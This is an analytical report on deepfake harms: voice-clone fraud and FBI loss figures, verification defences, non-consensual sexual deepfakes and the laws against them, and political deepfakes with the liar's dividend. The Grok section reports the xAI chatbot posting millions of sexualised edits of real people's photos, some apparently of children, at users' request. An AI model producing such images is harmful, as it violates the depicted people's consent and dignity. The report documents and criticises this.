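Fraudsters usually use the deepfake only to attract the victim. In cryptocurrency investment scams, according to the FBI, they then move the conversation to a messaging service and direct the victim to a fake trading platform, which displays invented profits to encourage larger payments. When the victim tries to withdraw money, the fraudsters demand taxes and fees. Most of the deception takes place over weeks of text messages, so a victim may lose a large sum without hearing the cloned voice again. AI can help with these messages too, by writing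 thousands of different conversations at once.

Some impostors want access rather than money. The FBI reports job interviews in which applicants' lips didn't match the sound, or a cough came without visible movement, which suggests that they may have been using a voice deepfake. They generally appear to want to get into a company's computer network. Reported losses from employment scams involving AI came to almost $13 million in 2025, but financial loss is a poor measure of the harm done by impostors who want access.

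### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from the public, and its figures for 2025 are the first to include a category for AI. It received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, mentioned AI. The table shows some of the main types of fraud:

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
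|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | 135 | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support fraud | $2,135 million | 574 | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | 626 | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | 260 | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | 22,364 | $893 million | 4.3% |

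Most frauds like the one against Fideuram count as business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier, by email or other means, to obtain a payment. Distress scams fall under confidence and romance fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams that used voice cloning, about 0.6% of the losses in complaints mentioning AI and 0.02% of all reported losses.

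None of these totals measures cloning. The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" when it refers to artificial intelligence. The fraudster may have used a chatbot to write emails or a fake dating profile, without imitating any real person. The label would also cover complaints about fake investment schemes that promised profits from AI, and complaints from people who wrongly suspected that a real voice was synthetic.

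AARP, an American organisation for older people, presents the $893 million as losses from AI-related scams, "including voice cloning" in family emergencies. The total does include those scams, but 71% of it is investment fraud, and the FBI doesn't say how much of that involved a deepfake. AARP's wording could easily lead a reader to conclude that cloned relatives account for much of the money.

The total can also be much too low, because many victims report nothing, and those who do complain mention AI only if they know or suspect that it was involved. The most convincing clones are the least likely to arouse suspicion. A grandmother who believes that the caller was a human impostor, for example, will report the call without mentioning AI.

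The FBI points out that AI-related investment losses are a small part of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams, and says this shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be right, but the share would also be small if most investment scams used no AI.

The executive frauds provide somewhat better evidence of undercounting. Prosecutors attribute $129 million in losses over 20 months to one alleged group, while complaints about business email compromise that mentioned AI came to $30 million in 2025. The comparison is only suggestive, because the figures cover different periods and some of the group's alleged victims were outside the United States. But it does show that a few large cases, reported elsewhere or without any mention of AI, could multiply the FBI's figure.

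The report's breakdown by type of crime also covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 complaints that mention AI, and $799 million of the $893 million. The FBI assigns each complaint just one type and doesn't explain why the other 8,868 are missing. The shares in the table above could therefore be too low, even for complaints that mention AI.

### Why growth rates mislead

Companies that sell deepfake detectors often publish surveys in which many people say they have received a cloned call. These companies benefit from alarming results, but the method is weak regardless of who uses it. Suppose one adult in a thousand has received a cloned call and recognised it, and 5% of the others wrongly believe they have received one. In a survey of 10,000 adults, about 510 would say yes, and 500 of them would be mistaken. An error rate of 5% is plausible, since listeners in experiments mistake real voices for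 synthetic ones far more often than that.

Growth percentages can make a small number of fraud attempts look large. A company that finds 2 attempts among its customers in one year and 40 in the next can announce growth of 1,900%. The rise may reflect more fraud, but it may also reflect more customers, a new detector or staff who have started looking for fraud. The percentage means little without the number of attempts and the number of calls examined.

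The FBI's report gives no earlier figures for AI-related complaints, so a better growth rate can't yet be calculated from its data. The rise in impersonation fraud as a whole isn't a substitute. Complaints about government impersonation rose by 87%, from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, but only 260 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. Even if the true number involving AI were ten times as high, AI would account for less than a fifth of the increase.

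Losses from business email compromise have changed much less. They were $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. If cloning executives' voices or likenesses had made this fraud far more profitable, losses should have risen more sharply. Cloning may still have had an effect without raising the total much, by replacing other methods or making up for better defences.

### Defences that do not depend on hearing the fake

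Listeners often can't tell a clone from a real voice, so it is safer to check a request in a way that doesn't depend on recognizing the voice. Common advice includes calling back, agreeing on a code word, requiring a second approver and delaying payments. Neither the reports on these cases nor the FBI's figures measure how many frauds the first three prevent, so the case for them rests on how they work and on individual incidents. For delays, there is some related data.

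**Calling back.** The person who receives the request hangs up and calls the supposed sender on a number they already have. This works because a voice clone doesn't give the fraudster control of that person's phone. Molesini had a number for Messina, and calling it would probably have ended the fraud. The call wouldn't have broken the promised secrecy, because Messina supposedly already knew about the deal.

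Calling back works only if the number comes from somewhere other than the suspicious message or call. Joining a meeting arranged by the sender doesn't verify who they are, as the Arup case shows. Calling back can also fail if criminals have taken over the real person's telephone number, which is known as a SIM swap. The FBI received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, fewer than one in a thousand of all its complaints that year. A more common problem is that the real person may not answer. The teacher could be in a lesson when her mother calls, and the fraudster may already have explained why she can't be reached.

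**Code words.** A family can agree on a word that a caller must give before anyone sends money. Cloning a relative's voice doesn't reveal the word, so this works even against a perfect clone. It is better than asking about a shared memory, which a fraudster might find on social media. The word no longer protects the family if they write it in messages that someone else can read. The method also depends on a frightened person remembering to ask for the word and refusing to accept an excuse. A test would need to establish whether people do this in a real emergency.

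Requiring two people to approve a payment helps if the second person checks the request independently. At Fideuram, the head of finance was second in the chain, but the fraudsters had prepared him with a message of his own, so his agreement with Molesini made the request look more credible. Requiring the second approver to call the supposed originator on a known number would have been a stronger safeguard than a second signature.

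**Delays and recalls.** A waiting period gives someone time to notice a fraud before the money leaves. At Fideuram, the first payment went out on the day of the first message. A two-day delay might have helped, but only if Fideuram had used the time to check the request. In Williams's account, Banco BPI raised the alarm after it received the money, so delaying the payment would also have delayed that warning.

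Recalling payments after they are sent comes closest to having a measured result. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transactions or groups of transactions worth $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%. Fideuram recovered a similar share, 56% to 58% depending on the source. An average victim shouldn't expect the same result, because the team can act only when it learns of a fraud quickly and has the details of the receiving account. The frozen money equaled about 3% of all losses reported that year.

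A warning from outside can help expose a fraud without anyone having to judge whether a voice or an email seems genuine. In one of the FBI's examples, from April 2025, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to an account that the recovery team had already reported in another fraud. The receiving bank recognised the danger and contacted the sending bank, which checked the payment instructions, found they were false and issued a recall.

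Recalls are less useful against false endorsements. Complaints that mentioned both AI and cryptocurrency accounted for $659 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, and cryptocurrency is harder to recover than a bank transfer. The FBI has therefore tried to reach victims before they pay more. In 2025, its Operation Level Up contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that this saved them $226 million, about $60,000 each, though that depends on how much more they would otherwise have paid, which nobody can observe. A defence that starts only when the victim becomes suspicious would not yet have helped most of these people.

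## Sexual images made without consent

A sexual deepfake can hurt its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, whereas impersonation fraud fails if the victim doesn't believe the replica. Checks such as calling someone back to verify their identity therefore don't protect the subject of a sexual deepfake. Sexual deepfakes are a type of non-consensual intimate imagery, which covers sexual or nude images of a real person, whether authentic or synthetic, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent.

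### Where the images come from

Early face swaps took skill and many pictures of the target. Diffusion models made the practice much easier, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of an anonymous message board. Sexual deepfakes now come from face-swap forums, "nudify" services, image models adapted to one named person, and general chatbots that can edit photographs.

A nudify service turns a photograph of a clothed person into a nude image. The software invents the body based on the pictures it learned from, so the result doesn't show what the person really looks like undressed. *From Celebrities to Anyone* summarises the first systematic audit of these businesses, which covered 20 paid websites and found that some also depicted the subject in sexual positions.

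For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) tested ten nudifier sites with a realistic picture of a person who doesn't exist, to avoid undressing anyone real. No site rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The main safeguard was a checkbox or pop-up asking users to confirm that they had consent. The test doesn't show how the sites treat photographs of real people, but an operator can't tell from a checkbox whether the user is telling the truth.

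The leading sites drew more than 38 million visits in October 2026, 6.3 million of them from the EU. Visits don't reliably indicate how many images were made, since a person may return many times or leave without making any.

*How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) traces what these businesses depend on, from training data and models to search engines, app stores, advertising, hosting and payment. Mantzarlis found that the sites still relied on large mainstream companies to operate, and that at least two labelled their image model as a freely downloadable one from a major technology firm.

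Some users adapt an image model to one person, mostly with LoRA, and publish the resulting small model file. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted these files on two large repositories up to December 2024. On one repository, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "celebrity", and users had downloaded these 14.9 million times in about two years. Uploaders used the tag loosely, including for someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues also labelled 15,349 models from two popular families by hand. About 2,080 depicted identifiable people, 96% of whom were women.

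It is less certain how many of these models people use for sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and relied on names, tags and descriptions. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". The repository prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages but did not clearly prohibit models that could make them, so uploaders had a reason not to state a sexual purpose. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) found a similar pattern in paid requests for deepfakes of real people. Of 321 requests, only 24 were openly explicit, though 289 concerned women and 31 concerned men.

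### The closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes opened in 2018, a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum, and became one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes. At its peak in 2023, it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. It shut down in May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn permanently. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, but nobody has confirmed that the bill caused the closure.

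Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined what happened on three other sites that host such material. They needed an estimate of how much people would have posted if neither event had happened, and built one from sections of the same sites devoted to other pornography:

gapₜ = Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼ · Xⱼₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of posts in the deepfake section in week t, and Xⱼₜ is the number in ordinary section j. The weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are set so that the weighted sum closely follows the number of posts in the deepfake section before the events. If two ordinary sections had 500 and 1,000 posts and weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the expected number of posts in the deepfake section would be 700. If it actually had 900, the gap would be 200.

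To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each ordinary section as if it were the target. They compared the size of each section's gap relative to how well its estimate had fitted before. If the deepfake section has the largest relative gap, ahead of 26 others, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Section | Average gap in posts per week | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
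| Message board, adult requests | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Site A, deepfakes | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the closure moved activity elsewhere instead of suppressing it. The data support the lack of suppression better than the move. Posts on site A began to rise in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The message board had been offline for eleven days in April, which complicates before-and-after comparisons. Better image generators could also have increased AI-made posts everywhere without affecting ordinary pornography, and the method would then attribute the increase to the bill. Still, if the two events had deterred many people, activity should have fallen somewhere, and none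 of the five sections shows a statistically reliable drop.

In the study's random sample of 1,000 opening posts from the message board's request section, 86% were requests for a synthetic sexual image of someone. Most seemed to be about private individuals, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X. From late December 2025, users could ask that account to alter a photograph of a real person, for example by removing clothes or adding a bikini, and Grok posted the result publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January,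 compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

Two separate analyses estimated how many of the pictures were sexual. Conger and colleagues, at *The New York Times*, ran 525,000 of them through one AI model that found women and another that judged sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They put the share with sexualised images of women at 41% or more, about 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning research group, drew a random sample of 20,000 from a total of about 4.6 million over eleven days and analysed it with the help of AI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces its results:

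| Category | In the sample | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualised images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 |
| Sexualised images of people who were probably children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 |

The sample is large enough to make the first estimate precise. The second is based on 101 images, so the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 from sampling error alone.

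The Center counted a picture as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. It didn't assess consent, according to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, so the total includes any pictures that people requested of themselves. The figure of 23,000 pictures of children is an estimate, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives it as a minimum and describes the pictures as images of child sexual abuse. A picture of a child in swimwear may meet the Center's definition without meeting a legal one. Comparing Grok's total with the 43,000 videos on MrDeepFakes also needs care, because those were sexual videos and many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis. Grok's pictures were also new because they could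 appear in public under the woman's own post.

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images, though subscribers could still make them. About a week later, it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content privately. According to Indicator, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and removes child abuse material, reported that people had used the app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13.

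Several countries temporarily or permanently blocked Grok, and others opened investigations.

 

The bans came within weeks, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). The larger cases have moved slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, began investigating X in January and can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Ofcom (2026) published an update on the case in October. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In December, Vergnolle called that investigation a critical test of the law.

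### How many people are affected

Surveys ask about different things, so their results are easy to misread. For *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries. Of these, 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in 2024. Hawkins and colleagues cite two other surveys of teenagers.

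Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual images made without consent.

| Group | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in ten countries | Say they have been victims | 2.2% |
| Americans aged 13–20 | Say someone made a sexual deepfake of them | 6% |
| Americans aged 13–20 | Know someone who was a target | About 13% |
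| British teenagers | Have "experienced" a sexual deepfake | 13% |
| American high school students | Have heard of one showing someone linked to their school | 15% |
| Women in the European Parliament | Appear in, or have their name linked to, such material | About 17% |

Many of the answers in the middle of the table can refer to the same image. If a boy makes a deepfake of one girl in a school of 1,000 and 150 pupils hear about it, then 15% know of a case, although only 0.1% are victims. Surveys of victims miss cases, because people can report only the images they have found out about. Age and date also affect the results. Teenagers have classmates with the same apps, and the adults answered before chatbots such as Grok made it so easy to edit a photograph.

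The figure for the European Parliament depends on what counts as exposure. Of the 50 members whom Shultz and colleagues identified, 46 were women. Only eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images of themselves live on the sites. Another 22 had a page that gave their name with a biography or portrait and linked to a nudify tool. Such a page can distress the person it names, but it isn't evidence that anyone has made an image. Other results were old search entries whose content may have been deleted or may never have existed.

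The Internet Watch Foundation found 3,440 AI-made videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. A steep rise is plausible because video generators improved greatly between those years, but the starting number was so small that the growth rate means little. The total includes only videos that analysts found. Like other figures on child abuse material, it counts files, so it doesn't show how many children appear in them. One child may be in hundreds of videos, and some videos may show no real person.

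### What victims report

Research on victims describes emotional distress, humiliation in front of people they know, harassment and extortion. In their summary of this research, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro add that the images often come with identifying information, which can lead to stalking.

The person who makes the images is often someone the victim sees every day. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) reports that in October 2023, more than 30 girls at a New Jersey high school learned that male classmates had made sexual deepfakes of them. *My body is not your Porn* (2026), a history of digital sexual violence in South Korea, describes a pupil who took pictures from a teacher's family wedding photographs and opened a fake social media account in her name, with invented messages and sexual deepfakes.

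Some victims withdraw from public life. The Indian journalist Rana Ayyub wrote in 2018 that she had become much more cautious about what she posted after a sexual deepfake of her spread online. Shultz and colleagues call the practice a systemic threat to women in European politics, but their audit measured exposure, not whether anyone left politics because of it.

These accounts show that the harm can be serious, but they are weaker evidence of how often it is. People who come forward, or whose cases reach a court or newspaper, may have suffered more than most victims, but shame and fear of further attention keep others silent. The accounts could therefore make serious harm seem either more or less common than it is.

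### Whether it matters that nobody believes the image

Suppose a colleague makes a realistic sexual video of the teacher, labels it "fake" and shows it to the staff. Nobody believes that she took part. Most people who have thought about such cases think the video still wrongs her, even though it doesn't deceive anyone, as a lie that damaged her reputation would. They give different reasons for this view.

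One reason is privacy. The American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Sexual Privacy* (2019) that privacy includes control over how others see and use one's body and sexual identity. On that view, the colleague made a decision that belonged to the teacher, whether or not viewers believe the video is real. This stretches the ordinary meaning of privacy, which usually concerns true information, because the body in the video is invented and discloses nothing about the teacher.

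On the dignity account, the video degrades her by turning her into material for other people's use. The account also fits a case from the Grok episode, in which Indicator reports that Grok put a swastika bikini on a photograph of a Holocaust survivor. No viewer could have mistaken the image for a real event, but it is hard to deny that it wronged her. Many insulting cartoons also degrade people, though, so dignity alone doesn't settle which images a law should forbid.

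A narrower test is whether the video violates sexual autonomy, which is a person's right to decide whether and how to take part in anything sexual. The video shows the teacher in a sexual role she never accepted, and her agreement to appear in a recorded lesson doesn't cover that. This test explains why consent matters so much and why a harsh but non-sexual caricature does not violate sexual autonomy.

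The difficult case is a video that its maker never shows to anyone. In *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* (2020), the philosopher Carl Öhman asked why making such a video should be wrong if a private sexual fantasy about the same person is not. He answered that the practice must be judged as a whole, and that it overwhelmingly targets women and helps keep them subordinate. The figures on who appears in these images support the first of these claims about women. A simpler difference is that a video, unlike a fantasy, can leak, which puts the woman depicted at risk but does not by itself harm her.

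Defenders of free expression reply that art, satire and political speech often show real people in ways they would hate, and that a rule against offensive pictures would let powerful people suppress criticism. This reply is much weaker against a rule limited to realistic sexual images of identifiable people who haven't consented, because a satirist can make nearly any point with a drawing. The US Supreme Court drew a related distinction in 2002, when it struck down a ban on computer-made sexual images that only appeared to show children but noted that altered photographs of real children affect those children's interests.

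### What the law requires

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. This includes a deepfake that a reasonable viewer couldn't distinguish from a real picture, even if it fooled no one. If the person shown is an adult, the publication must also cause harm or be intended to cause it. The law doesn't cover creating an image without publishing it. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

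The removal duty raises the strongest free-speech concern. A platform that must decide within two days, and risks a penalty only if it leaves an unlawful image up, will tend to delete lawful images too. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil-liberties group, objected that the Act has too few safeguards against requests made in bad faith. The duty also helps only people who know an image exists and can find it. Its effect is still uncertain, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's data end in September 2025, eight months before the duty began.

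The law in England and Wales goes further. Sharing an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent became a specific offence in January 2024. Critics objected that the law did not cover creation, and since February 2026 it has also been a crime to create such a deepfake or ask someone else to. Shultz and colleagues report that the UK, like the US, now requires these images to be removed within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of such images.

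The EU has instead banned the tools. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, put into service or use in the EU an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Under the conditions quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to make such material, or if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks it only by using the system to make such material.

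The second condition means that a general chatbot can fall under the ban even if its maker never intended it to undress anyone. It also makes a checkbox a poor defence for a nudify site, since a checkbox can't reliably prevent misuse. But many of the pictures that caused the outcry over Grok would probably remain legal under this rule, because they showed people in bikinis, without exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The Commission's guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

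National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to Jarovsky, the limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones. A nudify business with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, which may not deter an owner who expects to reopen under another name.

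On the first day of the EU's ban on AI nudification, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites from Germany and Italy. The only one that seemed to have closed was subject to Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a ban, but the result suggests that few operators closed in advance for fear of it.

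The European Commission has also asked companies that lead users to these tools, namely Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, how they keep nudify apps off their services (*EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*). Shultz and colleagues would go further and give payment companies, hosts and domain registrars legal duties. The end of MrDeepFakes shows that losing one supplier can close a large site. But activity on other sites did not fall afterwards, so such pressure would probably have to reach many sites at once.

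## Faked public figures and doubt about real recordings

A faked recording of a politician can make people believe something that never happened. Because such fakes exist, people may also dismiss a genuine recording. Teaching people to distrust recordings can protect them from fakes, but it can also help a politician who wants to deny a real one.

### The robocall in Joe Biden's voice

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received an automated call in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. It urged them to save their vote for November, although voting in a primary doesn't stop anyone from voting in the general election. Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports 20,000 recipients. Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips,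 admitted commissioning the call and said he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. Phillips's campaign said it had known nothing about the call.

In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that cloned voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FCC later fined Kramer $6 million because the calls displayed a false caller number, and the company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. In June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, after his lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party hadn't approved it. That defence wouldn't be available in a general election, so the acquittal is a poor guide to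 how a jury would treat a similar call there.

Biden won the primary easily through write-in votes, but this doesn't show that the call kept nobody at home. Even a good study might have missed a small effect. If half of 20,000 people would normally vote, the standard error of their turnout is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20,000) = 0.35 percentage points

Chance alone could then move turnout by about 0.7 points either way, or 140 voters. If the call had kept 100 people at home, a comparison with similar voters who hadn't received it probably wouldn't have detected the difference.

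### Whether a fake video deceives more people than a fake text

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested the common fear that video is uniquely deceptive. In autumn 2020, they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed. Some saw a feed that included an invented scandal about the Democratic politician Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The video deceived 42% of those who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. The video worsened people's feelings towards Warren slightly more than the other versions did, but the difference was too small to be reliable. The video also wasn't significantly more damaging than an ordinary attack advertisement.

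Video with sound even helped people spot fakes in the experiments by Groh and colleagues. In the first, which had 501 recruited participants and used fakes voiced by actors, accuracy rose from 57% with transcripts to 86% with video and sound. The two studies measured different things, but neither found that video made false claims more credible.

Fakes may not affect reputations in the same way they affect belief. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people and found that videos substantially harmed the politicians' reputations, while text-only fakes did not. This contradicts the result for Warren, and it is unclear whether the scandal, the politician or the quality of the fakes explains the difference. Viewers can also reject a video and still think less of the person in it. In an experiment with more than 3,000 adults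 in the United States and the Netherlands, described in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact checks reduced belief in the fakes but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The harm had largely faded within a week, however.

Whether people recognise a fake also depends on what the politician appears to say. In a second experiment by Barari and colleagues, only 21% of people recognised as fake a clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89% recognised as fake one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Lucas argues that the more scandalous a fake is, the less credible it is, which limits its power to cause a scandal. This is reassuring about invented confessions, but less so about messages such as the Biden robocall, whose dull instruction could have done harm without shocking anyone.

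These experiments used fakes made between about 2020 and 2023. Better software produces fewer visual faults for viewers to notice. Groh and colleagues' test, which paired an actor's voice with genuine footage, suggests that a flawless picture would also make a fake voice more convincing.

### How much a warning removes

The EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. Such a rule protects viewers only if they disregard what they know to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this with a video in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others a specific warning that this video was one. The table shows how many then judged the official guilty and gave the video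 as a reason:

| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video of an actor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Specific | 47.1% | 65.8% |

When noise covered the confession, the figure was 10.4%. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. Disbelief in the warning may explain some of the remaining influence but not all of it, because 44.7% of participants who had seen a warning and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty. In a later experiment, which used a deepfake of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat, the equivalent figure was 50%.

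The groups in the table had only 34 to 40 people each, and the scenario may have inflated the effect. Participants knew about the official only from the video, and some may have answered as if the question were about a fictional story, in which a man can be guilty even if the video of him is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, found the same pattern in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician of being the driver. A warning made them less certain of his guilt, but they remained more suspicious than people who hadn't seen the video. In the second experiment, some heard that the witness had fraud convictions, but this and a warning together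 removed only about half of the video's effect.

Spearing and colleagues suggest that a correction leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event. If the politician wasn't driving, someone else must have been, but people who were warned still don't know who. They may keep the false explanation because they have no other. If so, a correction should work better if it also explains what really happened, but the experiments didn't test that.

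Labels help people remember which clips were fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues, 2024), 204 people watched labelled clips of Biden and later correctly recalled 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the real videos. But remembering that a clip is fake doesn't cancel its influence. The bribe video still influenced people who accepted the warning about it.

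Warnings also reduce the effect of genuine recordings. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly labelled the real confession a deepfake, the share of people who relied on it to judge the official guilty fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. They advise against general warnings, because these make people doubt videos without helping them recognise which ones are fake. In Groh and colleagues' unprompted test, people who had first seen an obvious deepfake voiced suspicion of later fakes about 7 percentage points more often, but they also voiced suspicion of real speeches about 6 points more often.

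### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron gave the name "liar's dividend" to the benefit that a public figure gains by calling genuine evidence fake. The tactic works better as fakes become more common. Suppose that politicians deny every fake video of themselves and half of the real ones. If 1% of damaging videos are fake, a video that a politician denies has a 2% chance of being fake:

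0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.02

If 20% are fake, the chance is 33%. The liar's denial is now more believable, even though the evidence against him or her is as good as before.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with 15,287 American adults, that tested whether this happens. The experiments used offensive or embarrassing remarks that four former politicians, two from each party, had really made. Participants read a report of the remarks or watched the video, and then saw either no response or an invented reply from the politician. In one kind of reply, the politician said that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents for spreading a falsehood.

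The results are in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's support for the politician varies. A gain of 0.2 would move an average person from the middle of the range to about the 58th percentile. The table compares the first experiment with an exact repeat of it:

| Scandal and date | Gain from casting doubt on all information | Gain from blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, February 2021 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
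| Text, November 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Video, February 2021 | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Video, November 2022 | Not reliable | 0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no reply opposed the politician. When the politician falsely claimed that the story was misinformation, opposition fell to between 32% and 34%. The claim won over some people from the opposing party as well as the politician's own supporters. It gained more support than an apology, by 0.10 standard deviations, but not reliably more than a plain denial, so mentioning misinformation may have added little to simply lying about the scandal.

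The weaker results for video suggest that people still trusted footage more than a written report. The wording may have contributed, because politicians in the video condition claimed that someone had made a deepfake, a more specific accusation than calling a story false. The claims worked against video only once, just after the 2022 midterm elections. By then, only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in the first experiment. Greater awareness may explain the change, but so may stronger partisan feeling after an election or the different pool of participants.

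Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found a large liar's dividend for video in early 2024. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, real footage of an American state politician slurring a speech, with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement that either called the video a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politicians' leadership at 4.39 and 4.07 after the false deepfake claim, and at 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology.

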